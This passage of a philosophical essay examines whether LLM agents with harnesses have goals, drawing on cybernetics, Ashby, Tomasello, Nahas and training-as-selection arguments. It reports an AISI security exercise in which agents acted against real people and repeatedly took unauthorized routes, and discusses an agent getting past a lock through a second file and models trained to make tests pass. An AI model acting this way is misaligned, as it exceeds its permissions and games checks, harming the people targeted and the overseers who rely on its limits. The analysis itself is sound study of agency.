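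Perrier and Bennett build up an agent in stages to see whether these problems go away. With a single call, there is only a question and an answer, and nothing distinguishes the agent from the model. Adding the earlier conversation makes the replies more coherent, but the continuity depends on whoever selects and summarizes the text. They regard a memory store as more text of the same kind. Memory stores raise new puzzles, since two agents can share a model but have different memories, and one agent can switch between memories. Tool use leaves a useful record of actions, but the model still chooses those actions by generating text.

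One objection is that an agent's identity doesn't matter if the agent does its job. The reply is that it may matter a great deal when the stakes are high. People and companies change too, but a person remains the same person however anyone describes her, and stable legal practices hold a company together.

Perrier and Bennett use "persistence" to mean remaining the same agent across separate runs, whereas the behavioral criteria require only a steady goal state. A hospital can keep a patient's blood pressure within limits even though the nurses change every eight hours, because each nurse reads the chart. The harness's record can likewise keep a goal state steady when the model remembers nothing, so the model's statelessness is mainly a reason not to draw the system's boundary around the model alone.

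Randomness and sensitivity to wording are more serious, because they could change the goal from one call to the next. Perrier and Bennett accept that how much these features matter is largely a question for experiments. The results so far are mixed. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift in newer models under the original pressure, but Ozer and Nti found that the tone of the prompt changed how often some models used workarounds.

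Wang and colleagues treat the whole loop as a control system, an approach they call Agent Cybernetics. In their account of programming, the code is the thing under control, the model is the regulator, and the list of passed and failed tests is the feedback. If there are five tests and only the third fails, the feedback is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. This contains less information than a torpedo's error of 8 degrees, which gives both the direction and the size of the turn it needs. A 0 shows only which test failed, so the agent has to work out how to change the code from the error message and from what the model has learned about programming.

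Wang and colleagues also propose a way to keep the goal fixed. As the record of a long run grows, the original request becomes a smaller part of it, and the agent may start aiming only to make the current piece of code work. They therefore recommend that the harness restate the specification every 20 to 50 steps, together with what is finished and what still fails. If the same failures remain after several of these checks, an outer loop reformulates the goal or asks a person for help.

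The idea of two loops comes from Ashby. His homeostat changed its settings and kept its limits, but the outer loop in these agents can change the goal. A system that adopted an easier goal after every failure would not be persistent. To judge whether one of these agents is persistent, an observer would have to know which changes of goal the developer had allowed.

Under Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as in the disturbances it has to counter. For example, if eight obstacles each require a different response and an agent has only five responses, it will fail to overcome at least three of the obstacles. The harness supplies the agent's tools, so removing one can reduce the agent's responses and make it less plastic even though its model has not changed.

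### Tomasello's thermostat

The psychologist Michael Tomasello defines goals in terms of a feedback loop. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that a machine that acts intelligently on its own must have a goal state, perceive whether its surroundings match it, and be able to act if they don't. He called a fan "dumb" because a person decides when the room is too hot and switches it on. A thermostat does this without a person. Tomasello granted that a person sets the temperature, but said the thermostat "has that goal". He also counted a traffic light on a timer as dumb, and said his daughter had suggested adding a camera to watch for the longest line of cars.

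He did not apply this consistently to living things. Later in the interview he guessed that single-celled organisms probably have no goals, although he stressed that he was speculating. If a thermostat qualifies, the single-celled *Stentor* seems to qualify too, since it tries one response after another until the irritation stops.

His standard for psychological agency is higher. A passage from his book, quoted in emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023), requires flexible action toward a goal, even in novel contexts, and not just a fixed response to each stimulus. A thermostat always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so it would seem to have a goal without being an agent of this kind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the thermostat a delegated system and its setting a minimal mandate, but also denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it does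 not appraise the significance of what it senses.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that researchers who want more human-like AI could learn from how animal agency evolved. According to a second-hand account, the You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, he also denies that current language models have goals, because they respond to prompts rather than acting to bring the world into line with a goal. The same account says he allows for future systems that can perceive and act in virtual surroundings.

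If the account is accurate, what Tomasello's view implies about AI depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A model that answers one question and waits for the next is like the fan, since a person decides whether the answer is good enough. The invoice agent is more like the thermostat. The request describes a goal state, the test shows whether the program matches it, and the agent acts when it doesn't. By the standard in the interview, the model with its harness has a goal during the run, even if the model alone does not.

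### Purposes that someone else supplies

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes researchers on the AISI incident, in which agents acted against real people and organizations during a security exercise. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks calling this "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible. She is right that people chose the goal and gave the agents the means to pursue it. But in some runs, agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, which the request alone does not explain. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, emphasized that agents repeatedly chose unauthorized routes that looked useful. This is compatible with Mitchell's view, because people can give an agent a goal without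 choosing how it pursues that goal.

It is less clear whether an end that someone else supplied is the agent's own. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful because its own mechanism steers it, although engineers had decided that it should hit ships. Nahas uses "intrinsic" differently, following Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from a maker or user, whereas an organism's own activity directs it toward growth, survival and reproduction. The torpedo and the invoice agent are both intrinsically purposeful in how they operate, but people supplied their goals.

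Nahas argues that the cyberneticians reversed the order of explanation when they used machines as a model for organisms. Goals have to originate in agents, which for Nahas are systems that pursue a way of life, and machines have functions only because they contribute to the goals of such agents. On this view, the invoice agent's purpose is the developer's.

One could object that an accountant who audits a firm at her employer's request has the goal of finishing the audit. Nahas could answer that the accountant adopted that goal for her own reasons, such as earning a living, and that the invoice agent has nothing comparable at stake. This difference is important, but it need not affect how either responds to a missing receipt. It therefore bears on whose purpose the behavior serves rather than on whether the behavior meets the criteria.

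Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, distinguish being goal-directed from being self-directed. In their theory, something outside a system always guides its goal-directed behavior, so a system can be goal-directed even if its goal arrives in a prompt. Some biologists question whether organisms need a special notion of agency at all. *Biological agency* argues that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

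### Training as a history of selection

Natural selection gave organisms their feedback mechanisms, and training may have done something similar for language models. Suppose developers rewarded a model during training whenever a test passed. Repairs that led to passing tests would become more likely, so the trained model would write such repairs partly because similar ones had led to passing tests. This is roughly what Wright required of goal-directed behavior. Wang and colleagues likewise describe reward training as a feedback loop outside the one that runs during a task.

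Like the rerun program, training of this kind tries things and checks the results, but it also changes the model so that the model is more likely to do what worked. The rerun program keeps nothing from a failed attempt when it starts again.

Knowing how a model was trained can also help identify the goal of its behavior. If a program calculated the reward only from whether the tests passed, the model's habits exist because they made tests pass, not because they repaired faults, even if they usually did both. But this only explains how the habits arose, and the model may since have learned to respond to something else, such as the wording of a request.

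Some of the relevant history belongs to people rather than the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that models learn first from text that people wrote, which contains their solutions and corrections. A repair may appear often in that text because it worked for programmers. A model that reproduces the repair is using a method that other people's successes selected, and it may do so without knowing what those people were trying to achieve.

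Even a history of direct reward doesn't show what the model learned. It may have learned to aim at a passing test, or it may have learned a set of methods, such as looking for a second file when it can't change the first. Either would get the invoice agent past the lock. To tell them apart, a developer could leave a familiar method available but stop it from affecting the test, and let the agent discover this before it starts. If the agent uses the method anyway, it is probably following a habit, like a rat that keeps turning left after an experimenter has moved the food. A developer who knew what training included could also create an obstacle unlike any in it.

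The distinction becomes less sharp if the model can combine routes. With four kinds of step and sequences of up to three steps, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible sequences, most of which the model may never have tried. If the model selects a new sequence because it would make the test pass, and switches to another when the first would no longer work, it has learned the end as well as the routes.
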